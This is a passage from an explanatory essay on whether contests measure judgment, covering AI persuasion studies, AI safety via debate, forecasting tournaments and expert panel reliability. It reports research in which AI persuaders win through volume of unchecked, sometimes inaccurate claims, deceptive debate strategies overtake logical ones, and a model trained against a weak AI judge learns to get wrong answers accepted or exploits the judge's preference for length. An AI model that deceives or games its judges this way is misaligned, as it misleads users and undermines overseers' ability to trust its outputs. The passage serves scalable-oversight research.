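The shifts are relative to people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. The tournament seems to have found better persuaders, but its winners also had three hours of practice and much larger bonuses than the random laypeople, so selection may not explain the whole difference. The elite debaters did only about a point better than the tournament winners, which could be chance, even though they had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The researchers also couldn't detect differences in persuasiveness among the 56 individual debaters, so a ranking of them by attitude change would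 have been mostly luck.

The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7). The limits also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

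Being persuaded by a lot of evidence is reasonable if the evidence is true. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for more of the variation in persuasive effect (89%) than the number of accurate claims did (75%). Listeners also couldn't recognize falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and others, 2025) had already found that the methods that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. Persuasive systems can be accurate, and some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, but a contest scored by attitude change doesn't reward accuracy.

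The ranking also depends on when the organiser measures the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Why the truth might have an advantage

A contest in which the truth helps a debater win may still be possible. In the chats, persuaders had no opponent to challenge their false claims. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems answer a question and argue in turn, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

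"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know everything about either place, because each debater looks for whatever would change the judge's mind, and the debate therefore follows the line of argument that matters most.

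A mathematical example is cleaner. Suppose Alice says there are 90,000 prime numbers below 1,048,576, but there are 82,025. The judge can't count them. Bob asks Alice how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Her two figures have to add up to 90,000, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. They repeat this with the half he picked, and after 20 halvings Alice is left with a false claim about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime, and Alice loses. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick calculations could settle every problem in a large class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games.

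In a small experiment in "AI safety via debate", an AI judge that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and could adapt the lie during the game.

These games differ from a championship in ways that all make the true answer more likely to win. Debaters choose what to defend and may agree with each other. One exposed flaw is enough to defeat an argument, however many other points its author made. Neither player can fake a pixel or change the definition of a prime number. The honest player still has to find the flaw, and the judge has to recognise it and act on it. Irving and colleagues worried that judges might fail to do so because people tend to accept arguments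 for things they already believe.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on debates they ran on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They countered several dishonest tactics by changing the rules. For example, to stop debaters from shifting what they meant by an ambiguous statement, they let opponents question a copy of the debater made at the moment of speaking, which a human team can only approximate. They found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, where finding the flaw can be much harder than knowing that there is one.

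A dishonest debater can make an error hard to find by building a long argument from many supporting claims, each of which would be true about half the time even if her answer were wrong. Some of the claims will then be false, but neither debater knows which. If one step in 1,000 is false and the judge has time to check 20 at random, the judge will find the error only 2% of the time. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater could also say about a long argument that is sound.

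Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few. This is a serious problem for the truth-advantage claim, because experts often know things from experience that they can justify to a layperson only with a long argument.

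*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules that put the burden on whoever makes the argument. One debater, Alice, breaks her case into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, states a probability for each. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and they debate that claim further. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing from an error that she can't locate herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average using a comparable amount of computation to Alice.

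The drawback is that some true arguments lose. If a conclusion requires 100 independent steps to be true, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion to 37%, so Bob can defeat the argument by raising slight doubts about each step. The guarantee for an honest Alice covers only what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of individual claims barely change the probability of the conclusion. The first version of their paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem that the July 2026 version corrects. The result assumes ideal players and doesn't show how many of the arguments people care about are stable.

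### Early experiments with known answers

Most tests of debate with human judges have used questions about long stories from a reading test called QuALITY. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and others found that debates of one or two turns did not make judges significantly more accurate. Julian Michael and others got better results in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate worked in that study with strong human debaters but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

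In 2024, Akbir Khan and others showed that stronger AI debaters could help weaker judges in the same kind of test, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Zachary Kenton and others then found that debate did not consistently beat asking the judge the question directly on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Much of the earlier gain may therefore have come from debaters passing on evidence that the judge lacked.

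Khan's finding suggests that a tournament for persuasion might also select for truth. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They wrote 35 debating strategies for a language model, including logic, flattery, emotional appeals and lying. The model used these strategies to debate questions about stories that the judge hadn't read. In each of 20 generations, the bottom half of the strategies were dropped after a round of matches, and a model wrote variations on the rest. In one run, a strategy's Elo rating correlated at 0.89 with how often the judge chose the correct answer when both debaters used that strategy.

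That is a surprisingly good result for a contest that rewarded only winning, but it probably overstates the link. The run used only ten questions, and the strategies included a family that the researchers had bred to be inept. Very bad debaters both lose and confuse the judge, which raises the correlation without showing that ratings can tell good debaters apart. In another run, logical strategies led for most of the generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers should not train for persuasion alone.

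### Human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgments about ten scientific and technological developments from people who knew little about them. One question was whether the supercomputer Frontier had broken the "exascale" speed barrier in 2022 or only a lower one. Some participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy argued for its assigned statement in three turns of at most 100 words. Others instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

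| What people did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Only the gain in the first row was statistically significant, and it is less impressive than it looks. In that row, 38 of 92 answers were correct before the debate and 53 after it. With so few people, the true rate after the debate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 67%, so this group alone doesn't show that readers of a debate do better than chance. The group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so changing answers at random would have tended to raise its score.

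Two further groups read debates of the same kind before discussing them with others. Including them brings the total to 324 people, of whom about 48% were right before reading and 59% after. This larger sample is better evidence that the debates helped, though the improvement is closer to 10 points than 16. More confident people were also right more often. In a pooled sample where 61% were right overall, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

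The single adviser in the experiment had to defend a false statement half the time, so it couldn't help people much unless they could tell when it was wrong, and evidently they couldn't. Most real advisers recommend what they think is right. The experiment shows that an opponent protects people from an unreliable adviser better than their own questions do, but it is weaker evidence of how debate compares with honest advice.

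### Juries and weighted votes

Irving and colleagues suggested that several judges might be less biased than one. Carro and colleagues tested this by grouping their judges' answers and counting votes. Majorities were right 43.1% of the time before reading the debates and 62.5% after. When votes were weighted in proportion to each judge's stated confidence, so that one judge at 90 outvotes two at 40 and 30, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after, the best result in the study. These percentages imply 72 groups, so after the debates weighted voting was right in only two more groups than plain voting, 47 compared with 45.

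Simple probability explains most of the benefit. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When p is 59%, this comes to 63%, close to what Carro and colleagues observed. When p is 41%, it comes to 37%. A jury magnifies whatever tendency its members have, so it helps only if something else, such as the debate, has already made the typical judge more likely to be right than wrong. It also helps little if all its members fall for the same rhetorical trick.

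Groups of people were no more accurate after discussing the debate (62.2%) than before (63.0%). Discussion can also do harm by leading judges to abandon right answers. In three-judge panels made up of copies of one AI model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone was wrong corrected the mistake only 18% of the time. This pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, and discussion made mixed panels of seven more accurate.

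### AI judges and useful critics

The effect of debate varied among the AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop might be due to chance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate than the human judges did, and a skilled advocate for the false statement could still persuade them to abandon a correct answer.

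*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more precise account of when debate works. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second chose whether to endorse or criticise it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once the critic had spoken. Five combinations are too few to establish that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge, but the pattern makes sense, since a critic who knows no more than the judge has little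 to contribute.

Elasky and colleagues also found that the benefit came from having one independent criticism, and that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If this holds for people, much of what a debating championship tests, such as quick replies and a strong closing speech, does little to help the judge reach the right answer.

Debaters trained to win can learn to exploit a judge's preference for length. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it for convincing a weaker AI judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to get wrong solutions accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With an opposing critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed up. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote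 longer and longer replies and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain its criticism.

### Decisions about what to do

All of these experiments used questions with a known answer. Carro and colleagues left out matters of opinion because a judge who changes her mind about one hasn't necessarily improved her judgment. The same group had used such questions a year earlier in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), where four AI models debated 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions before an AI judge. OpenAI's o3 was the clear winner, with more than 70% of its debates. Yet the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever model argued for it. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge also favoured the second speaker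 in all but one pairing. The ranking may well be reliable, but without known answers nobody can check whether the judge's decisions were good.

The truth-advantage argument is also weaker when the question is what to do. The tenant from the earlier sections might ask whether to take her landlord to court. A debate could help with parts of this. For example, if the two sides disagree about how long she has to file, they can show her the law. But neither side can show her whether a court will believe her photographs, because that hasn't happened yet. Irving and colleagues make the same point about a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin is never revealed.

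Even if the two sides agree on every fact, she still has to weigh the money against months of worry and a possible bad reference. Unlike the question about prime numbers, this one can't be narrowed step by step to a single point that she can check. She may be the right person to weigh these things, since the worry is hers.

The rule that one exposed flaw defeats an argument also suits proofs better than advice. Settling a case out of court may still be the best option even if one of the five reasons given for it is bad. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state how confident they are in each point, so that opponents could attack a weak reason only if the debater had overstated it. They admit that people find such arguments hard to judge.

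Sometimes the wise answer is that the choice is too close to call, or that it depends on something nobody knows yet. Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater who says so and can defend it. In a championship, a speaker assigned to argue for suing would lose by admitting either.

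## What forecasting competitions measure

Events determine the scores in a forecasting competition, so contestants don't have to convince a judge or voter. Unlike a championship debater, a forecaster can admit that a question is too close to call. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a forecast of 50% has the best expected score.

### Scoring a probability

The best-known measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a landlord will return a tenant's deposit by the end of March. If the landlord returns it by then, the forecaster scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If not, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who gives every event a 50% chance always scores 0.25.

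Squaring the difference removes an incentive to exaggerate. The table shows the average score that a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely should expect from stating various probabilities, under the Brier score and under a rule that uses the unsquared difference.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
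| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best by stating the probability she believes. If she were scored on the plain difference between her forecast and the outcome, she would do best by claiming to be certain. Metaculus' logarithmic score is also proper, but it penalizes a forecaster much more heavily for giving almost no chance to an event that then happens.

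The statistician David Aldous splits the expected score into two parts. As Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, shows, if an event has a true chance p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part, p(1 − p), is irreducible chance. It depends only on the event, so it is the same for every contestant. The second part is the square of the forecaster's error. If the true chance that the landlord pays is 70%, the first part is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% can expect 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, and one who says 90% can expect 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25.

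A tournament can compare forecasters even though nobody knows the true probabilities of the events. Irreducible chance affects everyone's expected score equally, so the difference between two people's scores over many questions estimates the difference between their squared errors relative to the true probabilities. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, use this to answer the common objection that nobody can tell whether 60% was a better guess than 40% for a one-off event. The method can show that one forecaster is more accurate than another, but not how close either is to the true probabilities.

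A single question is very weak evidence of who forecasts better. If the landlord has a 70% chance of paying, a forecast of 90% is worse than one of 60%, but it scores better whenever the landlord pays. Over 100 separate questions like this one, the forecaster who says 60% would finish ahead about 84% of the time.

The sceptic's second premise, that an evaluator's verdict settles the match, is false for forecasting competitions. A persuasive explanation can't change the outcome being forecast. People still have to word the questions and rule on what happened, and the blogger Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets are prone to tricks with the wording. But luck is the main reason the ranking differs from forecasting skill, and luck, unlike persuasiveness, tends to average out over more questions.

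### Fame and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions in the 1980s, after noticing that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going. He asked for predictions that he could check, and waited. The specialists turned out to be "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps", in the words of Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

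Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) also reported that the experts most in demand with the media tended to be less accurate than less prominent ones. His explanation was that audiences like confident experts who apply one big idea to everything, and that these experts are often too sure of themselves. If so, the more popular political pundits tend to have worse judgment, as in Plato's example of the cook and the doctor. A vote among viewers would then have been a poor way to rank the pundits' judgment. The finding concerns one profession, though, and doesn't show that fame goes with inaccuracy in others, such as surgery.

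### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, paid for a large search for people who forecast well. Its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament ran for four seasons between 2011 and 2015, with five competing research teams. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the data from the winner, the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead. The project's forecasters answered 498 questions about world politics, economics and security. Each question stayed open for weeks or months, and forecasters could change their probabilities as news came in.

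*Forecasting Tournaments* attributes the project's success to training people to avoid common biases in reasoning, having them work in teams and prediction markets, moving the best into elite teams, and using algorithms to combine everyone's forecasts. The win was therefore partly due to the organisers. Organisers can win such a contest with ordinary forecasters if they train them well and combine their forecasts cleverly.

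Members of the elite teams became known as superforecasters. The project chose them by results alone, taking the top performers at the end of each season. Some of them must have been lucky, and lucky people should fall back towards the average the following year. In a 2015 passage that Aldous quotes, Barbara Mellers and others in the project reported that superforecasters defied this expectation two years in a row and "maintained high accuracy across hundreds of questions".

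That is strong evidence against pure luck, but it doesn't show how accurate the superforecasters already were when they were chosen, because working alongside other excellent forecasters probably made them better. Karvetski and colleagues found that among the project's forecasters in general, accuracy in the previous year predicted a person's accuracy better than any other indicator they tried, including how people updated their forecasts and the quality of their written reasoning. Forecasting skill therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait that scores can measure.

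### Why the best forecaster may not win

Picking out a group of good forecasters is easier than picking out the best one. Aldous simulated 100-question tournaments between two forecasters. A forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points won 78% of tournaments against one who was typically off by 15 points, and 92% against one who was typically off by 20.

In a large field, however, it is more likely that at least one worse forecaster will beat the best one by luck. Suppose all 100 questions are even chances. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores 25.0. A worse forecaster says 40% or 60% at random, scoring 0.16 when the guess leans the right way and 0.36 when it leans the wrong way, for an expected total of 26. But if at least 56 of the 100 guesses lean the right way, the worse forecaster beats the perfect one. Aldous puts the chance of this at around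 15%. With 50 such rivals guessing independently, at least one is almost certain to beat the perfect forecaster.

Aldous then simulated 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points, forecasting events whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won. The most accurate contestants all gave nearly the same probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. The less accurate contestants gave many different sets of answers, and by luck one of those sets usually fitted the outcomes better than the true probabilities did.

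The result depends on some forecasters being almost perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 10 or 15 points, the better contestants became more likely to win than the worse ones, although winners still ranked lower in accuracy than one might guess. Forecasters of real political events are unlikely to be within a point or two of the true probabilities every time, so the version with larger errors is probably more realistic.

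The simulation also assumes that errors are independent, both between contestants and across one contestant's answers to different questions. Aldous calls this assumption unrealistic. Real contestants read the same news, and if it is misleading, most of them will tend to err in the same direction. They then submit fewer distinct sets of answers, so it is less likely that one will match the outcomes by luck.

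The superforecasters' record suggests that real tournaments identify skill better than the simulation implies. If top finishers were usually mediocre forecasters who got lucky, their accuracy would have dropped the following season, and it did not. But the project promoted a whole group of top performers and tracked them over hundreds more questions. Its results support choosing a group of high scorers and testing them again, and give little support to treating the winner of a single tournament as the best forecaster in it.

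Prizes for coming first also weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts on average, but a contestant who wants to win needs an unusually good score, and can accept a worse average to get one. Against 50 rivals who guess 40% or 60% at random, a perfect forecaster who honestly says 50% would come first less than once in 1,000 tournaments. If he guessed like the others, his chance would rise to about one in 51, but his expected score would be one point worse. Aldous cites Jens Witkowski and others, who have designed contests that restore the incentive. An organiser can also reduce the problem by spreading the prize money over many places.

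### People against AI systems

Forecasting competitions have become a popular way to compare people with AI, since no model can have memorised the answer to a question about next month. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, developers enter bots in a tournament every four months, and a hand-picked group of human "Pros" answers some of the same questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports how a team of the best bots has scored against the Pros, where a score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

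| Season | Best bots' score per question against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to establish which team is better. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could be somewhat better, but the bots are no longer 20 points behind. The best people may still have an edge, since four of the ten Pros finished above every bot. However, Pros took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

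AI has done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which people and bots enter together. In September 2026, AI systems took the first two places, and AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that no AI had won before. De Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that bots held five of the top ten places shortly before the summer contest ended. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, nevertheless compares such results to exhibition matches. Aldous's paradox is a reason to agree with him, because first place in a large field depends partly on luck. The comparison between teams on identical questions is better evidence, and it suggests that the teams perform about equally.

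Results from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, also suggest a draw between superforecasters and the best AI systems. Harford reports that superforecasters typically score 68.9 on its index, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8, where always saying 50% would score 50 and perfect forecasts would score 100. Based on Harford's explanation of the index, 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, and 62.8 to about 0.138.

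In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported a likely tie, but the AI models and the superforecasters had answered different questions. The superforecasters answered theirs in 2024, and the institute adjusts statistically for the difficulty of each set. It admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, whereas superforecasters correctly kept theirs unchanged when there was no real signal from the US Federal Reserve. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, and one example proves little. But its objection matters for measuring judgment, because a contestant who copies a good crowd can score well without having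 any insight.

De Neufville once thought that forecasting depended heavily on a feel for how things tend to go, which people acquire by living. He now suspects that people often use judgment because proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week, and one bot read Amharic election results from Ethiopia to answer a single question. A high score therefore reflects skill at gathering evidence as well as weighing it. This doesn't matter to someone who just wants accurate probabilities, but to find out which contestant reasons better from the same evidence, the organiser would have to give everyone the same documents and let nobody search for more.

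### A field that changes fast

Forecasters also earn good records on particular subjects at a particular time. People who earned their reputations in geopolitics have found AI progress hard to predict. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

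This ordering would have surprised anyone who went by track record or signs of bias, two of Goldman's five sources of evidence, because the superforecasters had the best record and the company leaders had the most obvious reason to exaggerate. Alexander adds that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. A 5% forecast for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.90, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

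Events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20, so that miss alone wouldn't discredit anyone. Many misses in the same direction are more damaging, but counting them as separate failures exaggerates the evidence. If AI improves faster than someone expected, their forecasts about mathematics, coding and revenue will all be too low. Todd also chose which forecasts to compare, although he counts his own among those that were too slow.

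Alexander's observation that top forecasters have made the same mistake every year is harder to dismiss, though he notes that some experts dispute that there is a problem. One likely cause is that good forecasters start from how often similar things have happened before. This works well for elections and ceasefires, but much less well for events without precedent. Johnson and colleagues listed unfamiliar situations among the problems that call for wisdom, and a record of forecasting familiar situations can't show who would handle unfamiliar ones well.

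### From a probability to a decision

Aldous and Bruss give an example that shows why accurate forecasts matter but aren't enough. A couple planning a wedding must choose now between an outdoor and an indoor venue. They would prefer the outdoor venue if it stays dry and the indoor one if it rains. Suppose they rate each of the four combinations of venue and weather out of 100.

| Venue | Dry | Rain |
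|---|---|---|
| Outdoor | 100 | 20 |
| Indoor | 70 | 80 |

For the first couple, choosing outdoors gains 30 points if it is dry and loses 60 if it rains, so they should do so only if the chance of rain is below one in three. A second couple feel the same except that they would hate to be stuck inside on a fine day, and rate that at 40. Choosing outdoors gains them 60 points if it is dry and loses 60 if it rains, so they should do so unless rain is more likely than not. Given the same 40% forecast, the first couple should book the indoor venue and the second the outdoor one. A forecasting score cannot show whether a couple know what they want.

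The example also shows when errors do harm. If the true chance of rain is 40%, telling the first couple 60% does no harm, because they go indoors anyway. If they are told 30%, they go outdoors and lose six points on average. Aldous and Bruss show that, across many decisions with different tipping points, the average loss from an error grows roughly with the square of the error, just as the Brier penalty does. This is a good argument that Brier scores measure something useful to decision-makers.

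Forecasting competitions are poor measures of judgment about unlikely events with large consequences, however. If a dam has a 1% chance of failing and a forecaster says 0.1%, the error adds less than 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, but a town that relied on the forecast might decide not to repair the dam. A forecaster who treats all remote dangers as negligible can therefore do very well in a tournament and still give dangerous advice.

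In a tournament, the organiser chooses the questions. Outside one, much of the skill may lie in seeing that everyone is debating the wrong question, or in thinking of an option nobody had mentioned. A forecaster might correctly put the chance of rain at 40% all summer without suggesting that the first couple hire a marquee. De Neufville makes a similar complaint about forecasting as people have practised it, arguing that decision makers can do little with the probability of one outcome unless they also know why it is likely and what would make it more or less so.

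Conditional questions are closer to real decisions than ordinary forecasting questions are. A forecaster might be asked whether crime would rise if a city cut its police budget, rather than just whether crime will rise. If the city keeps its budget, no event settles the question. If it cuts the budget and crime rises, the cut may not be the cause, since financial trouble might lead to both. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute is now testing causal forecasts on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. For real-world questions, some researchers use substitutes such as reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers.

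Forecasters also don't have to act on what they predict. A manager who sees that a project has an 80% chance of failing should try to save it, and if she succeeds, her original forecast will score 0.64. A colleague who said 20% and did nothing will score 0.04. Asking what will happen if nobody intervenes can avoid this, but it makes the question conditional again, and nobody will find out the answer if she saves the project. Likewise, the tenant may get her deposit back because a pessimistic forecast led her to send the landlord one more letter.

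## What expert panels reward when they rate advice

Organisers can ask experts to compare advice instead of waiting to see how it turns out. A housing lawyer can tell whether the deadline in the tenant's letter is real, which most arena voters can't. But a panel's ranking is weak evidence of judgment unless experts broadly agree with one another and tend to favour the advice that is right.

### Whether experts agree

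In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. After practising for 90 minutes with a shared marking scheme, the psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and how clearly the chatbot stated its own limits.

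The usual measure of agreement for such scores is the intraclass correlation:

reliability = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance from disagreement and error)

This measure of agreement equals 1 if the raters always give a reply the same score. For a single psychiatrist it was 0.269, so almost three quarters of the variation in scores came from something other than the replies. A common guideline calls anything below 0.40 poor. Agreement was highest on active listening, at 0.295, and lowest on boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot stated its limits, at 0.087. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, where bad advice does more harm, than about replies on ADHD.

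The psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries in a consistent way. One gave 92% of the replies a 2, including 96% of those that a more lenient colleague gave a 4. In an interview afterwards, the strict psychiatrist said a chatbot earned a high mark only if it reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, since it couldn't know how isolated they were or whom they could turn to. The lenient colleague thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy. The third psychiatrist cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe reply a failure if it was so cold that the user closed the chat.

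Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such scores produces a compromise that matches nobody's clinical judgment. Three raters can't show how common each view is among psychiatrists, and their later explanations may be tidier than the thinking behind their scores. Still, a rater who gives nearly every reply the same mark is clearly applying a rule, and more practice with the marking scheme probably wouldn't have changed that rule.

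A tournament would remove some of this disagreement. The intraclass correlation here is lower when one rater is consistently stricter than another, and that strictness wouldn't affect a choice between two replies. But a psychiatrist who would give both replies a 2 for boundaries has no basis for choosing between them.

Diabetes specialists agreed with each other about as little as the psychiatrists did. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) had six senior British clinicians and a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 answer the same patient questions about glucose monitor readings. Three of the clinicians rated each answer without being told who had written it. Single-rater reliability was 0.272 for overall quality. It was highest for empathy and practical next steps (both 0.324) and lowest for clinical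 accuracy (0.087).

The specialists agreed more about some other qualities than about factual accuracy. This may be partly because most answers were fairly accurate, with a typical score of 4 out of 5, so the raters had few clear errors to agree about.

In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), 15 counselling experts rated 18 simulated counselling sessions. Single-rater reliability was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the five scales, and 0.03 on the fifth, which covered how well the counsellor dealt with a client's reluctance to change. The simulated clients were so compliant that the experts saw hardly any reluctance.

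### Why some panels agree more

Other panels have agreed much more closely. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) had five senior specialists rate diagnoses and prescriptions that 60 physicians and 16 AI models had written for 60 real patients. Reliability ranged from 0.748 for instructions on taking the medicine to 0.940 for the Western diagnosis.

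Those figures describe the average of five raters, which is steadier than one rater's score. For a single specialist they correspond to about 0.37 and 0.76. The models also differed widely in quality. One diagnosed the same lung disease in 42 of the 60 patients, including one with kidney disease. Another prescribed the same decoction 32 times. Specialists can agree that such answers are bad even if they hold different philosophies of medicine.

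Such contestants can greatly increase reliability even when the raters are no more careful. Suppose disagreement and error contribute one unit of variance, and real differences in quality contribute 0.37. Reliability is then 0.37 / 1.37, or 0.27. If the organiser adds some terrible entries, so that quality contributes three units, reliability rises to 3 / 4, or 0.75. When Xie and colleagues looked only at prescriptions by human physicians, five-rater reliability fell from 0.870 to 0.668. The lower figure is equivalent to about 0.29 for one rater, close to the figure for the psychiatrists.

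The diabetes study shows the same effect. Inter-rater reliability was 0.272 across all the answers, but only 0.154 among the chatbot's answers and 0.045 among the clinicians'. The raters agreed mainly that the chatbot's answers were better, giving them an average of 4.37 out of 5, against 3.58 for the clinicians'. They also guessed correctly who had written an answer 81% of the time, so some of their agreement may reflect a shared reaction to the way chatbots write.

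Experts will therefore probably agree least when the contestants are close in quality. That is often when an organiser most wants their help, because organisers don't need a panel to reject a clearly bad contestant, such as a doctor who gives every patient the same diagnosis.

### What more raters can fix

Adding raters helps when each makes separate mistakes. The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

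reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

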